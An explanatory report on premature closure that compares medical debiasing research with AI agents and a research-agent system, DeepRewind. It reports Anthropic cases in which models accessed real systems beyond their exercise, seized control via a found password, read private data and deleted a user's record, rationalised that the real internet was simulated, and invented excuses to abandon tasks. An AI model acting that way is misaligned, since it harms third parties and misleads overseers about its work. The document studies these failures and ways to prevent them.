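Less anchoring doesn't always mean more accuracy, either. An independent expert had said that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the Opel and sell it for 4,500. Among the experts who heard 5,000 marks, the average estimate fell within this range for those who gave no counter-arguments, but below it for those who did. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement.

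### Why ten reasons can be worse than two

Looking for too many counter-arguments can also backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had students read about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students learned who had won, and some of these then listed ways the other side could have won. All the students estimated how likely the winner's victory had been, and those who knew the result tried to answer as if they did not.

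| What the students did (second experiment) | Average probability of the victory |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won and listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won and tried to list 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Knew who won and tried to list 10 alternatives | 68% |

The rise from 48% to 58% is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Trying to list ten alternatives doubled this bias. These students listed almost nine on average, but they found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the other side had had little chance. The harder a student found the task, the more likely the actual outcome seemed.

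This is partly sensible, since someone who searches hard for a flaw and finds none has reason to be more confident. But these students had found several times as many alternatives as the group that stopped at two. The task felt hard because the researchers had set a high target, so the difficulty was not evidence about the war. A later pair of experiments, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. Listing 12 alternatives increased the bias, but the trend reversed when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

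The safest approach may be to ask for one or two good reasons. Mussweiler and colleagues cite a study by Chapman and Johnson in which giving a single reason against the anchor eliminated its effect. But listing two alternatives did not significantly reduce hindsight bias compared with listing none.

### Deliberate reflection

Medicine's structured version of the technique is called deliberate reflection. It uses the kind of table that Mamede's residents in Brazil filled in when they studied similar-looking diseases. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe the procedure:

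1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings for it, the findings against it, and the expected findings that are missing.
3. Name an alternative diagnosis and do the same for it, then repeat with another.
4. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

Suppose a woman with a history of heart failure arrives at hospital short of breath after a long flight. Her heart is beating fast, one calf is swollen, and her lungs sound clear. The doctor's first thought is heart failure. Two columns of the table might look like this:

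| | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Findings for | Known heart failure, breathlessness, fast heartbeat | Breathlessness, fast heartbeat, swollen calf, long flight |
| Findings against | Swelling in one leg only | None so far |
| Expected but missing | Crackling sounds in the lungs, swelling in both legs | Sharp chest pain, coughing up blood |

The breathlessness and fast heartbeat appear in both columns, so they do little to separate the two diagnoses. The swollen calf is much more useful for telling them apart. A doctor who had listed only reasons for heart failure could have counted the shared findings as support without noticing that they fit a clot equally well.

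The row of missing findings is especially relevant to premature closure because people easily overlook what is absent, even when it is strong evidence. If, among patients like this one, 80% of those with heart failure had crackling lungs and only 20% of those with a clot did, clear lungs would divide the odds of heart failure versus a clot by four. The doctor can also use this row to decide what to check next, but in most experiments the doctor works from a written case and cannot check anything.

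### Mixed results in trials

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Silvia Mamede's group tested deliberate reflection on 36 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated diagnoses for six cases. They then gave first-impression diagnoses for eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Finally, they reflected on those four and diagnosed them again.

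| Average score out of 4 | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Other new cases, first impression | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Cases resembling earlier ones, first impression | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| The same cases after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The earlier cases seem to have misled the second-year residents, and reflection restored most of their lost accuracy. But it also helped the first-year residents, who had shown no sign of this bias. At least part of the benefit may therefore have come from more careful diagnosis in general.

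Some of the improvement could also have come from seeing the cases again, because no group took a second look without using the procedure. A second look alone did little in the McMaster experiment, so it probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. A bigger limitation is that the residents used reflection only on cases chosen to mislead them, so the experiment can't show how often it would lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis of an ordinary patient.

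In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly assigned 186 students in Dublin to diagnose four cases either by first impression or with a reflection table in which they had to list two or six alternatives.

| Share of cases | First impression only | Table with 2 alternatives | Table with 6 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
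| First diagnosis correct | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 47% | 70% | 72% |

Reflection did not improve the final diagnoses. Students using the tables changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right ones to wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In more than a quarter of cases, they wrote down the correct diagnosis but chose another, as Kämmer's students sometimes did. The table had helped them think of the right answer, but they did not know enough to recognise it.

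Lambe and colleagues also looked for the backfire effect that Sanna's group had found. Students who were asked to find six alternatives managed only three on average, but did not become noticeably more confident in their first diagnosis than those asked to find two. The backfire effect may be weaker in diagnosis, or it may require a task that feels harder than this one did.

Reflection may have failed here because the students were inexperienced. Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already work through cases step by step, so they gain less from a procedure that makes them slow down. The cases were also difficult but not complex, and some earlier experiments had found a benefit only for complex cases.

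Across many studies, the average result is favourable. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) pooled trials of guided reflection and found an improvement of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, that puts a typical doctor who reflects ahead of about 65% of doctors who do not. The search for trials ended in 2016, so it missed the Dublin trial. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) analysed 26 studies covering a wider range of tools and found small improvements.

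Doctors may also need someone to prompt them each time. Kuhn and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to teach doctors the procedure through experts' worked examples was ineffective. Agents have an advantage here because software can show them the same table before every important decision.

### When are second thoughts worth having?

Reconsidering an answer can fix a mistake or spoil a correct answer. Suppose a share *a* of first answers is correct, and reconsidering fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

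(1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

and reconsidering helps only when *f* / *s* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). If half the first answers are right, reconsidering only has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If 90% are right, the rate has to be more than nine times as high.

Using reflection on every patient is therefore a poor idea. Stephen Pauker, who helped devise the treatment threshold, and John Wong made a similar point in an editorial on the 2010 experiment, writing that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" (quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). They also objected that the researchers had not considered the extra time reflection takes or explained how a doctor could tell when a useful shortcut had become a bias.

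The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes hundreds of steps, most of them sound. Making it reconsider every step could do more harm than good. Reconsidering makes more sense when the first conclusion is uncertain, or when acting on it could do serious harm.

### Asking an agent to defend itself

Anthropic's questioning of Claude Mythos 5 was more like asking for arguments in favour of an anchor. When asked why it was continuing, the model often took back its admission that it might be doing real harm, and it rarely stopped. In at least 37% of cases, it neither took back the admission nor stopped.

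Asking "Why are you continuing?" encourages an agent to give reasons to continue. The students in Mussweiler's study moved towards whichever side they argued for, and Mythos 5 may have done something similar. Considering the opposite would have meant asking, "What would you expect to see if this were the real internet, and have you seen it?" Anthropic does not report asking this, so it is unclear whether it would have worked.

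When the researchers asked the internal research model about bias, they pointed out that it had explained away signs that the situation was real. This came closer to asking it to consider the opposite, but in most answers the model admitted some bias and kept its conclusion.

This question was about the quality of the model's reasoning, and a model can admit that its reasoning is poor without going back to the evidence. In one answer that Anthropic prints, the model fully conceded the bias and said that demanding impossibly high standards of evidence for reality was motivated reasoning, but it did not change its conclusion. In another, the model did change its conclusion. It noted that it had no evidence that anyone was intercepting its connections, which its simulation theory required, and then said it would correct its notes. The row of missing findings is meant to expose this kind of gap,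 although a single answer doesn't show that noticing the gap caused the change.

### Asking who gave permission

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the clearest concessions. At first it usually told the researchers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. In one example it put the probability at 95%, arguing that taking part in the exercise was itself authorisation.

The researchers then asked who specifically had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system on the public internet. In every answer, the model conceded that its actions were not permitted. In the example Anthropic prints, the model also stopped looking for the hidden information and listed things it should not have done, including a request that had probably deleted a real user's record.

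The second question may have worked better because it asked about a particular fact, whether anyone had given permission, and the model could find no permission in its context to cite. By contrast, Mythos 5 could explain away almost any sign of a real system as part of a very good simulation. Opus 4.7 also had less to revise, since it already accepted that the company was real and only had to admit that it had assumed the rest.

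However, the question was leading. It described the target as a real company's production system, and in the printed example the model was also asked what it should do if it could not point to a specific grant of permission. A model that tends to agree with its user might concede even if it did have permission. Ruling this out would require putting the same question to an agent whose instructions did authorise the work, and Anthropic reports no such test.

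Asking about authority is not always enough. When the researchers asked the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 what gave it the authority to access other people's machines, it always said that the exercise did. It thought the machines were part of the exercise, so this answer made sense to it. The question put to Opus 4.7 left less room for that answer because it separated permission to take part in an exercise from permission to enter a real company's system.

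A specific question can also fail when the agent has a good answer based on false information. If someone had asked Mythos 5 who told it that it was offline, it could have pointed to Anthropic's prompt. Asking for a source exposes unsupported conclusions but does little when the source is wrong.

It is also unclear whether the concessions would have lasted. Anthropic counted the concessions in Opus 4.7's replies but does not report how often the model then stayed away from the company's system. Mythos 5 often ignored a clear reminder of its limits after a few turns of its own activity, and an admission might lose its effect in the same way.

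Anthropic warns that the wording of a question generally affected the answer. For example, a model often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" When asked about bias right after a key decision in its own transcript, Mythos 5 acknowledged it only about 23% of the time. The newest models acknowledged it far more often when shown the same transcript, but they were judging another model's work, which may be easier than admitting one's own mistake.

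### Counter-arguments from a prompt or an opponent

Other researchers have tried to build the opposite view into how a model answers. *DeFrame* (2026) has a model reassess its answer after considering the same question in a different wording. It compares this with earlier methods, some of which tell the model to treat social groups equally. Several of those methods reduced average bias, but many still left large differences between answers to different wordings of a question. This is consistent with Lord and colleagues' finding that telling people to be fair helped less than giving them a specific alternative to consider.

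In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, all seven models tended to react to framing in the opposite way from people, so a prompt that corrects for the human bias could make the models' answers worse. The instruction that seemed to reduce anchoring in those models asked them to restate the numbers, not to find counter-arguments. If models were anchored in the way Mussweiler describes, repeating the anchor should strengthen its effect, so anchoring in models may have a different cause.

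Debate gives the job of considering the opposite to a second copy of the model. One copy defends an answer, the other argues against it, and after one or more rounds they agree or a judge decides. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) argues that this can correct early errors because it forces counter-arguments into the discussion. Taking the most common answer from several runs does not do this, since every run may start from the same mistaken assumption. The paper studies slanted questions, such as one that assumes the food additive MSG is harmful, and finds that slanted wording can substantially change models' accuracy.

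An opponent could be especially useful where an agent has a goal to protect. Mythos 5 would have had to give up its plan if it accepted that its target was real. A second copy, assigned only to argue that the target was real, would not have had that conflict. It could have cited the evidence that separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised when they saw the tool results one at a time.

But an opponent will also find arguments against a correct conclusion, and language models can write fluent arguments for almost anything. When Sanna's students found it hard to think of reasons, they assumed that few existed. A judge reading a model's arguments could make the reverse mistake and assume that a conclusion is weak because the list of arguments against it is long and fluent. The judge would still have to know which arguments matter, and the students in Dublin got this wrong.

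## Does it help to keep a conclusion provisional?

Keeping a conclusion provisional means acting on it while deciding in advance what would reopen the question. Doctors do this routinely, but there is little evidence that it prevents misdiagnosis. DeepRewind, a system that does something similar for AI research agents, slightly improved their reports and reduced the number of conclusions that later evidence overturned. Letting an agent give up on a broken task can also prevent harm, though agents that stop too readily are not very useful.

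### The working diagnosis

A working diagnosis is a doctor's current best explanation of an illness, or a short list of possible explanations. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a cycle in which doctors gather information, interpret it and revise the working diagnosis, telling the patient how uncertain it is. Once only one or two possibilities remain, they check whether the leading one accounts for all the symptoms. This check matters most before a risky test or treatment.

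Doctors can start treatment before they are certain, and the patient's response then gives them more evidence. A doctor who prescribes an asthma drug and sees no improvement has learned something about the diagnosis, provided the doctor still regards it as open.

Medical notes often leave out the doctor's uncertainty. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2021) examined 850 admission records from a London hospital. About half gave a single working diagnosis, and 74% of those expressed no uncertainty. Some didn't need to, because a fifth of the single diagnoses only named a symptom, a physical sign or a laboratory result. But a colleague who reads "pneumonia" can't tell how much weight to give it, because the first doctor could have been 95% or 55% sure.

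Chen and colleagues suggest adding a certainty rating from 1 to 10 below the diagnosis. They hope having to choose a number would make doctors reconsider the diagnosis, but they did not test this. They also could not compare the working diagnoses with the final ones, so their study does not show whether the doctors who expressed no doubt were wrong more often.

*Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries*, a study of trauma patients, compared uncertain diagnoses with the rest. It counted a diagnosis as uncertain if the doctor had written a word such as "possibly" or a question mark. Doctors identified a larger share of the real injuries when their diagnoses were uncertain, but they also recorded significantly more injuries that the patients did not have. We would expect this if doctors write down more possibilities when they are unsure. The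 extra false alarms may be worth accepting to catch a bleeding spleen, which can kill, but each one can lead to unnecessary scans or treatment.

A doctor can write a vague diagnosis, such as "chest pain, cause unknown," and stop investigating, just as they can after diagnosing a heart attack. *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* found no significant difference in the use of diagnostic resources between patients who left with a vague diagnosis and those with a specific one.

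### Telling the patient what should reopen the question

Safety-netting deals with this problem by planning for the uncertainty. The idea comes from Roger Neighbour. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* describes his three questions, which doctors should ask themselves: what will happen if they are right, how they would find out that they were wrong, and what they would do about it.

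Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's cough comes from a chest infection. The doctor tells the patient that it should clear up within three weeks, and to come back for a chest X-ray if it doesn't or if they cough up blood. The patient can then reopen the diagnosis even if the doctor has stopped thinking about it, whereas a timeout usually depends on staff deciding to pause.

There is plenty of room for improvement. *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* cites a study of 3,298 UK patients whose cancer was discovered in an emergency, 41% of whom had seen a general practitioner (GP) at least three times in the preceding weeks and months.

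Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, say that safety-netting has become best practice, but that its use varies widely and doctors lack evidence-based guidance on how to explain it. Withholding it in a trial might be unethical because so many guidelines recommend it, so researchers tend to compare different ways of doing it or test software that helps staff follow up with patients.

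The most encouraging result comes from software that lets GPs record safety-netting advice and sends staff reminders. *CASNET2* (Fleming, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for a trial in which English practices would switch the software on at different times. A plain-language summary of the results, also titled *CASNET2*, covers 52 practices and 9,803 patients with cancer. After practices switched the software on, the average time from the first recorded symptom to a hospital referral fell by 42 days, and the average time to diagnosis fell by 25 days.

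These are large improvements, but the summary includes no margins of error, and it is unclear from it whether the analysis adjusted for other changes over the same period. The wait between referral and diagnosis also seems to have used up part of the time patients gained. A faster referral does not necessarily mean that a doctor corrected a wrong idea, because some may have suspected cancer all along and only needed a reminder.

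A randomised trial in Australia found no clear benefit from a related tool. In *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested software that searched patients' records every night for abnormal blood results that can indicate cancer. After a year, 76% of the flagged patients in practices with the tool had received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70% in the other practices. After adjustment, the difference was 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9). The researchers had expected about 30% of patients to receive follow-up without the tool, so there was much less room for improvement than they had planned for.

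Studies of advice to patients mostly measure outcomes other than missed illness. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 30 studies. Written advice reduced the odds of a return visit by 26% and of an antibiotic prescription by 34%, though the certainty of the evidence on prescriptions was very low. Fewer return visits could mean that parents had learned that a fever will pass, or that parents of seriously ill children stayed away. Missed serious illness was not one of the review's main outcomes.

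The same problem affects research on delayed prescriptions, which patients use only if their illness fails to improve. In *Antibiotic prescription strategies and adverse outcome for uncomplicated lower respiratory tract infections*, 14% of patients with a delayed prescription came back with new, worsening or persistent symptoms, compared with 20% of those given no antibiotics. But doctors chose which plan each patient got, and a patient who felt worse could start the antibiotics instead of returning. Starting them saves an appointment, but the doctor may never learn that the first diagnosis was wrong.

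How doctors express their doubts matters too. *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty* warns that doctors who handle uncertainty badly can delay a diagnosis by giving false reassurance, or cause needless anxiety. It also notes that few studies have looked at how to handle it well.

### How DeepRewind works

*DeepRewind*, published in September 2026, applies a similar idea to agents that search the web and write research reports. The system is built on an existing agent, Open Deep Research, and answers questions similar to Neighbour's each time the agent is about to accept a conclusion.

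1. The software keeps a graph, which is a set of items joined by labelled links. Some items are sources and evidence from the web, while others are the agent's own claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plans and draft passages. A link might record that a piece of evidence contradicts a claim, or that a passage depends on it.
2. When the agent is about to commit to a claim, a language model predicts how this would change the graph. The model may refer to sources and evidence but cannot add or alter them.
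3. The software estimates how hard the commitment would be to undo and blocks it if the risk is too high. The agent can then look for more evidence, keep several hypotheses open or reword the claim.
4. If the software allows the commitment, it stores a condition for withdrawing it. The condition requires a strong contradiction from a reliable source, and belief in the claim must also have fallen below 0.5.
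5. If later evidence meets the condition, the software withdraws the commitment and marks the plans and passages that depended on it as out of date. Findings with independent support stay in place.

The last step deals with everything the agent built on a wrong conclusion, which would otherwise remain after the conclusion is deleted. The software can do this without calling the language model again, because the graph already records what depends on what.

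The rule for blocking a commitment uses four numbers between 0 and 1:

risk = (N + L + C) / 3 × (1 − T)

N measures how much the commitment would narrow the hypotheses still under consideration, L is the share of the evidence that it would override, and C is the effort needed to repair the agent's work if the claim proved wrong. T is the estimated chance that later research would expose a contradiction. In the main experiments, the software blocked any commitment with a risk above 0.35. It also blocked any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a degree of belief close to 0.5.

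An agent comparing two ways to run an electricity grid without net carbon emissions might give renewables with storage a 62% chance of being better than a mix that includes nuclear power. Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty, and equals 1 when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If committing to renewables would raise the 62% to 95%, entropy would fall from 0.96 to 0.29, and N, the size of that fall, would be 0.67. If 30% of the evidence, weighted by strength and reliability, contradicts the claim, L is 0.30.

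To calculate C, the software counts 1 unit for withdrawing each dependent item and 2 for redoing it, then divides the total by a budget of 20. With four dependent items, C is 12/20, or 0.60. If there is a 20% chance that later research would expose a contradiction, the risk is (0.67 + 0.30 + 0.60) / 3 × 0.8, or 0.42, and the software blocks the commitment.

| Situation | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
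| As above | 0.42 | Block |
| The chance of exposing a contradiction is 50% | 0.26 | Allow |
| The agent has not found any contrary evidence | 0.34 | Allow |

The second row makes sense because an agent can safely accept a claim earlier when it is likely to find out if the claim is wrong, just as a doctor can send a patient home more safely with a good follow-up plan.

The third row shows a weakness. An agent that has looked only for supporting evidence has nothing to put in L, so its commitment looks safer even though premature closure is most likely in this situation. When the researchers read through failed runs, they found that reliable but incomplete evidence could make the estimate of lost information too low, so that the agent committed before exploring the alternatives.

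### Did it work?

The researchers tested DeepRewind with four models on two sets of 100 research tasks. It raised recall, the share of expected findings that appeared in the report, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The share of the reports' findings that matched expected ones also rose, by 3.1 points, so the higher recall did not come simply from longer reports. Runs took 14% longer. Even with DeepRewind, GPT-5.4, the best model, reached a recall of only about 40% on the easier set.

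The researchers' main result is a 59.1% drop in premature commitments, which they define as accepted commitments that later evidence from the same run overturns. This matches the drop in the average rate, from 34.0% to 13.9%, across three experiments with GPT-4o that gave the agent different starting beliefs.

This measure misses some of the worst cases. An agent that accepts a wrong claim and then stops looking will never find the evidence that overturns it, so its commitment does not count as premature. Delaying a commitment also automatically lowers the rate of premature commitment, because less of the run remains for contrary evidence to turn up. The improvement in recall is smaller but better evidence that the system helps.

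The researchers switched off parts of the system to find out which part mattered. These results are for GPT-4o on one of the two sets of tasks.

| Version | Recall | Premature commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Withdraws failed commitments but blocks none | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocks risky commitments but withdraws none | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Does both | 19.6% | 13.1% |

For these agents, most of the improvement came from blocking bad commitments rather than withdrawing them later. The last column understates the benefit of withdrawal, because a commitment still counts as premature even if the software later repairs the damage, but recall shows the same pattern.

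It is less clear whether the estimates of risk were accurate. The researchers did not check them directly, because nobody has recorded what the right values would be. Recall varied little with the model that made the predictions, from 18.8% to 20.1% across four models. All four may have predicted well, or the exact predictions may hardly matter. None of the tested versions blocked commitments at random or delayed all of them by a few steps, so some of the benefit may come from delay alone. In Zou's training experiments, stopping runs at random produced part of the gain from stopping them for a good reason.

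DeepRewind also made the agent harder to mislead. Before the agent began its research, the researchers planted misleading evidence in the graph that supported the claim under study, contradicted it or distracted from it. They then counted how often the agent avoided adopting the planted position before it had found independent support on the web.

| Planted evidence | Original agent | With DeepRewind |
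|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 43.8% | 72.4% |
| Contradicting | 38.2% | 76.0% |
| Distracting | 61.2% | 83.4% |

These differences are large, and they are more relevant to the problem of a false frame than the other results are. But all these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models might resist planted evidence better without help. The planted items also entered the graph as evidence that the agent could weigh, but Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access was in the agents' instructions, which an agent may never treat as claims to check.

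A stored condition also works only if the system recognises when later evidence meets it. Claude Mythos 5 labelled almost none of its tool results as signs of the real internet. If the same model had decided which evidence contradicted its belief that it was in a simulation, it might never have judged the condition for withdrawing that belief to be met.

### Giving an agent a way to stop

Stopping an agent from reaching a conclusion helps only if the agent can do something else instead. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, an agent had no honest way to succeed once its target had disappeared.

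When offered a penalty-free exit, Anthropic's internal research model took it within four turns of losing its target in every replay. Once the model was debating whether the internet was real, it took the exit within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The wording of the offer may explain part of the difference. The offer covered tasks that a fault had made impossible, which describes a missing target very well. It fits less well once the model thinks the target may be somewhere in a simulated internet, because the task then seems possible again. Anthropic does not report testing a broader permission, such as letting the model stop whenever it is unsure whether a system is part of the exercise.

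The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command for doing so from working.

In the meantime, the model kept working. It first looked for permitted ways to reach the target, then explored further and found an outside machine. A file there contained a password that gave the model full control. It collected more login details, changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. At one point it had written that the machines it could see were probably not part of its challenge.

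This model had reached the right conclusion about its task and tried to act on it. Better reasoning about the target might still have prevented the attack, but a working command very probably would have prevented it too. Anthropic did not rerun the exercise with the fault repaired.

### The cost of stopping too often

An agent that stops whenever it has a doubt would be safe but useless. Caution has already hurt performance in simpler tests, such as those by Handler and colleagues, where a safety prompt made Grok 3 less accurate on questions it should have answered.

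Needless stops add up quickly in long tasks. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions and has a 1% chance of stopping needlessly at each one. If these chances are independent, it will finish only 13% of its tasks. Cutting the chance to 0.1% raises this to 82%. Keeping the chance at 1% but having the agent check only the five riskiest decisions raises it to 95%. An agent that hesitates only before a few dangerous actions will therefore finish many more tasks than one that is hesitant in general.

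An agent's decision to stop can also be biased. An agent that decides too early that a task is impossible has closed the question too soon, just like one that decides too early that its target is permitted. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training for cases where the model argued its way to a convenient conclusion, and in 18.6% of the flagged cases the model had invented an excuse to give up. In one, it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. These cases made up well under 1% of all training attempts, but giving an agent an easy way to stop might make them more common.

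Fear of this problem has led to a mistake in the other direction. Anthropic left alignment environments out of Mythos 5's final training partly because it suspected they had made the model lazy. It no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness, and says removing them probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

An agent should hesitate more when its actions are harder to undo. DeepRewind's repair cost counts only the agent's own claims, plans and drafts, which is reasonable for a system that writes reports. It would be too low for an agent that can delete a user's account or publish software, because withdrawing the conclusion would not restore the account or remove the software from other people's computers. For such actions, the repair cost should also include damage outside the agent's notes, and the treatment threshold should be higher as a result.

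Developers would also need to measure needless stops along with harmful actions. Anthropic's experiment with the exit command used a task that really had broken, so it does not show how often a model given the same option would abandon a difficult task it could have finished.

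## Does a second reader who has not seen the first conclusion help?

Combining diagnoses that several doctors made independently is much more accurate than relying on one doctor, at least on written cases. Showing a second reader the first reader's conclusion moves the second opinion closer to the first, though it is less clear how much this harms patients. AI agents pose a further problem because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Using a different model may help, but the main experiment did not show whether the gain came from the difference between the models or from one being a better reviewer.

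### Why independence matters

Suppose three doctors answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one doctor alone.

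Independence also makes agreement informative. Two independent readers who are each right 70% of the time agree in 58% of cases and are right in 84% of those. A third reader can settle the other 42%, which gives the same 78.4% accuracy as having all three read every case. If the second reader copies the first, the two always agree, nobody calls the third reader, and accuracy stays at 70%.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when each reader is more likely to be wrong than right. If a misleading case cuts each reader's chance of being right to 30%, the majority of three independent readers will be right only 22% of the time.

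### Pooling diagnoses

Most diagnoses involve choosing among thousands of possible diseases rather than answering yes or no. Wrong answers therefore tend to differ from one another, so the right one can be the most common answer even if fewer than half the doctors name it.

In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) tested this on 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. Each person submitted a ranked list of diagnoses without conferring. The researchers gave one point to the first diagnosis on a list, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third, then added up each diagnosis's points across the group. If one doctor lists heart failure and then a blood clot, and another lists a clot and then pneumonia,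 the clot ranks first with 1.5 points.

An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was in its top three. Accuracy rose from 62.5% for one person to about 75% for two, 80% for five and 86% for nine. Pairs of non-specialists scored 78% on cases where a single specialist in the relevant field scored 66%. Part of the gain could have come from longer lists, since a person who names one disease has only one chance to be right. But groups of nine still did about 20 percentage points better than individuals when only the first choice of each person and each group counted.

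Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, found a flaw in the scoring used by Barnett's team, which merged different wordings of the correct diagnosis but not of the wrong ones. If three people described the right disease in three ways, it got three votes, but if they described the same wrong disease in three ways, their votes were split among three separate answers. The method also needs someone who already knows the correct diagnosis, so it could not work on a real patient.

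Kurvers and colleagues instead had software match every diagnosis to a standard medical dictionary. On 1,333 of the same cases, accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten. The scores were lower than Barnett's, probably because the software accepted only exact matches, but pooling improved accuracy just as clearly.

These cases came with all the evidence gathered, so the results do not show whether a group would order a test that one doctor had neglected. Everyone also read the same description. In Arzy's experiment, a single misleading detail fooled most of the doctors, so pooling their answers might only have made the mistake look more certain. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of cases from the platform in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They expect smaller gains in ordinary practice, partly because the platform's editors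 may favour interesting cases over simple ones.

### Second opinions with and without the first

A doctor who gives a second opinion often knows what the first doctor thought. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, studied how this knowledge affects dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin diseases by examining tissue under a microscope. In a randomised trial, 149 of them each read 18 skin biopsies, ranging from harmless growths to invasive melanoma, then reread them at least a year later.

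For some biopsies in the second round, the researchers gave the participant a real diagnosis from another dermatopathologist, always one that was more or less severe than the participant's own earlier diagnosis. For the rest, they said no earlier diagnosis was available.

Compared with seeing no earlier diagnosis, seeing a more severe one made participants 52% more likely to raise the severity of their own, and seeing a milder one made them 38% more likely to lower it. The pattern was similar among participants who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, which is another reason to doubt that doctors can protect themselves by watching for bias.

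The other diagnoses also drew participants away from correct answers. But the researchers always picked a diagnosis that differed from the participant's own, so a participant who had been right the first time could only see a wrong one. In ordinary practice, the first opinion is often right and may correct a second reader's mistake. The trial shows that a first opinion sways experts, but not that seeing one makes them less accurate overall.

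Whether to hide the first opinion depends on what the second one is for. The Medical Xpress article *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) quotes the researchers' advice to withhold the first opinion if the goal is an independent diagnosis. Most participants in the study said they would rather see it.

A first opinion's influence may also depend on the case. *ARE SECOND-OPINIONS OBJECTIVE?* describes a survey of 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel, who chose treatments for patients with no clearly best option. *Do first opinions affect second opinions?* (Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues, 2012) reports that another doctor's opinion affected their choices in some cases but not in others. More experienced doctors did not respond differently from less experienced ones.

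### Two readers for every mammogram

Much more data is available from breast screening. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on about 1.1 million women at 43 centres to compare screenings in which the second reader could see the first reader's decision with screenings in which the computer hid it.

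| Result | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagreed when the first wanted a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled in the end | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Second readers were more likely to agree with a decision to recall when they could see it. Disagreement triggers another look, so a second reader who conforms removes that safeguard. But the effect on patients was small. Hiding the decision was associated with two fewer recalls per 1,000 women, and the difference in cancers detected was not statistically significant.

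Even the small difference in recalls may not come entirely from hiding the first reader's decision from the second. Most centres always hid it or always showed it, so the comparison is largely between centres. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres where their decision was hidden, and what the second reader saw cannot have caused that. But at six centres that did both, hiding the decision still went with fewer recalls.

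Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison with a larger effect, in which the programme caught 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could. Nobody settled disagreements between the readers in that study, and hiding the decision also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been found by investigating more women.

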